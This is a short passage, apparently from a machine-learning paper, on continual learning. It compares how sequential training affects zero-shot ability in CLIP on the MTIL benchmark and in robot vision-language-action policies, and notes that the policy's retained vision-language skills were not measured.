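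Sequential training therefore does not have to erode zero-shot ability, even without a penalty or stored examples. CLIP's large losses on MTIL came from supervised training on tasks as different as aircraft, textures and handwritten digits, and LoRA alone only reduced those losses. The robot tasks were much more alike, and the held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, so the robot test is closer to recognising unseen classes of one dataset than to recognising flowers after training on satellite images. Practising related movements can directly improve a held-out task, which may be why zero-shot success rose. The experiments did not measure whether the policy could still describe pictures or answer questions, as its underlying vision-language model could before robot training.
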